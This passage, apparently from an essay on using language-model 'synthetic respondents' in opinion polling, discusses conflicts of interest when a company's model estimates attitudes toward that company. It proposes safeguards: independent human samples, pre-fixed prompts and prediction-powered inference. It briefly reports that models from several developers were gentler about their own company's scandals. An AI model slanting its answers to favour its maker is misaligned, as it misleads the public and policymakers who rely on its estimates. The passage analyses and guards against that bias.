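A laboratory that uses its own model to estimate public trust in its products benefits if the model overestimates that trust, even if nobody intended the error. A ministry has a similar problem if it uses a company's model to estimate public support for requiring that company to have a licence. Finke and Casper found that models from four of seven developers were gentler about their own company's scandals, although no one has shown that this tendency persists when a model plays a persona.

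Pollsters such as Verasight and Pew also have interests, and AAPOR's AI guidance came from a task force whose chairs work for Microsoft Research and Gallup. But a sceptical client can hire a second pollster with different interests, while only a few companies make the leading language models, and all of them have a stake in how governments regulate AI. AAPOR's code requires researchers to name a study's sponsor and original funder, but the company whose model supplies the answers may be neither.

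Human answers are also the best protection against bias from the company that made the model. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. If a model put this at 40%, even an unlimited number of synthetic respondents would give an estimate only about as accurate as one from a random sample of 99 people. Prediction-powered inference with a proper random sample would remove the model's average bias, so the company's partiality could only make the model less useful.

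The company could still influence the result by choosing the prompt, the weight λ or which figures to publish. An independent pollster should collect the human answers, and the researchers should fix the prompt and the method for setting λ before seeing those answers. They should also publish the human percentage next to the corrected one. In the ministry's example, these were 65% and 65.2%. With a model that predicts individuals so poorly, a difference of several points would be a reason to look for a mistake or manipulation.
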